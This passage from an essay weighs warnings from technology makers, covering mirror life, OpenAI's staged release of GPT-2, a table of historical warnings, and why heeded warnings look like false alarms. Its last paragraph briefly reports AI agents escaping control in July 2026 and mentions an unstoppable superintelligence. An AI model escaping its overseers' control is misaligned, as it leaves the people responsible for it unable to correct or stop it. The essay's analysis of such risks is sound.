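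Not everyone agrees. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, ranks mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, whereas Adamala said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the steps needed to build a mirror cell. Adamala would have researchers stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the machinery with which a cell makes proteins. Zhu thinks one could produce useful medicines, and his own research could suffer from such a limit.

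The warning has had an unusually large effect. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and officials signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research showed it would not pose severe risks. That year, two of the original signers wrote for Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy doesn't cover private funding, and restricting that would take a further law. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that there is no binding global ban.

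Researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026 that they had used non-living chemicals to assemble a cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The cell used molecules of normal handedness and was not fully alive, but a team trying to build a mirror cell could learn from it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) compares the new warning with the one from 1974. Biologists in 1974 could have done the experiments within weeks, and did most of them a few years later, so the world soon learned how dangerous they were. But if everyone heeds the warning about mirror life, no one will ever learn how dangerous it is.

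### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers called the decision to withhold the full model a publicity stunt.

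OpenAI gave up little by withholding the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, since it had no product to sell, and it received more press coverage than ever before. A month later it created a profit-making arm to attract investors, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. This sequence fits the theory that alarm advertises a product's power, although the timing doesn't show that the coverage brought in the money.

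The company released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. No wave of fake news followed, and people have cited GPT-2 as a false alarm ever since.

The label is only partly fair. OpenAI never claimed that GPT-2 would cause a disaster. It said it was not sure that withholding the model was right, and described the decision as an experiment in how to publish risky research. The harms it listed did arrive later, when spammers and scammers began using much better models. So OpenAI was wrong, or at least too cautious, about what GPT-2 would do, but roughly right about where the technology was heading.

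The episode should still make a listener somewhat more sceptical of later warnings from the same people, including Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. The group worried about a model that proved mostly harmless, so the listener should raise their estimate of how often it gives false alarms. How much they should raise it depends on whether they think withholding a model for nine months, out of admitted uncertainty, is the same sort of act as telling the world that AI might kill everyone.

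### Why the cases give no hit rate

| Case | Who spoke | What they stood to lose by it | What they stood to gain by it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, from 1953 | Companies, denying | Their reputation, if caught | Continued sales | The danger was real |
| Global warming, to 2013 | ExxonMobil's leaders, casting doubt | Their reputation, if caught | Freedom from regulation | The company's own forecasts were mostly accurate |
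| German atomic bomb, 1939 | Szilard and Einstein | Little | American action against a feared enemy | Germany never came close |
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | Franck's committee, Szilard and colleagues | Standing with the army | No money, and no publicity while the war lasted | The US used the bomb; an arms race followed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg and ten others | Time, and freedom from regulation | Public trust, and control of the rules | Scientists paused, then relaxed the rules; no known disaster |
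| CFCs, 1986–88 | DuPont, after years of denial | A small part of its sales | A market for substitutes | Governments banned the gases; ozone is recovering |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Goodwill among researchers | Publicity | Little misuse of that model |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards it | A research goal | Attention, and funds for studying the risk | Work stopped; nobody knows if the danger was real |

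The last column has too few cases to show how often makers' warnings are right. By one count, the makers who warned were right about the arms race and CFCs and wrong about recombinant DNA, GPT-2 and the German bomb, which makes two out of five. Even if these were a random sample of warnings, that result would be compatible with a true rate of anything from about 5% to 85%. A different judge could also score several of them the other way. Szilard, for instance, was wrong about Germany but right that somebody could build the bomb.

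The cases in this section are far from a random sample. Historians remember the Franck report because of Hiroshima, and journalists mention GPT-2 because OpenAI later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. If an engineer warned his employer about a product that is now forgotten, the warning, right or wrong, survives only in company files. Nobody knows how many such warnings there were, or how often they were right.

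Successful warnings are the hardest to judge, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm looks like a false alarm. If 50 of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and people act on 80 of the 100 without regard to which are right, always preventing the harm, then disaster will follow only 10. A historian who counts disasters will conclude that the speakers were right 10% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

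If the historian looks only at the 20 warnings that people ignored, the answer is correct here, 10 out of 20, only because people chose at random which warnings to heed. People are more likely to act on a warning that comes with good evidence. If they heed 45 of the 50 correct warnings and 25 of the 50 mistaken ones, they ignore 5 correct warnings and 25 mistaken ones. The historian will then calculate a success rate of 17%, which is still far too low.

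Even an accurate count of how many warnings proved right would not be enough for a listener to work out how much to update. The speaker in the earlier example, whose warning multiplies the odds of danger by ten, will be right in 53% of his warnings if one technology in ten is dangerous, but in only 9% if one in a hundred is, although he is equally good at telling dangerous technologies from harmless ones in both cases. To find the likelihood ratio, a researcher would also have to count the technologies whose makers said nothing, including the harmless ones, and nobody has compiled a list of harmless technologies whose makers did not worry.

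Some warnings can still be partly checked even though people heeded them. Scientists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA step by step while watching for harm, and the mouse experiment directly tested one of the worst fears. With CFCs, they could measure the ozone loss that had already occurred and work out how much worse it would have become. Both methods require a danger that people can safely observe in small amounts.

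Researchers can partly test the warnings about mirror life by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which don't reproduce, and Ornes reports that some scientists want more such experiments. But The Straits Times notes that nobody can confirm whether mirror bacteria would spread unchecked without making them. AI is in between. Companies can watch how today's models behave when they escape control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and can add capability in small steps. That will help them check warnings about models slightly more powerful than the ones they have, but will help much less with warnings about a superintelligence that nobody could stop once it existed.
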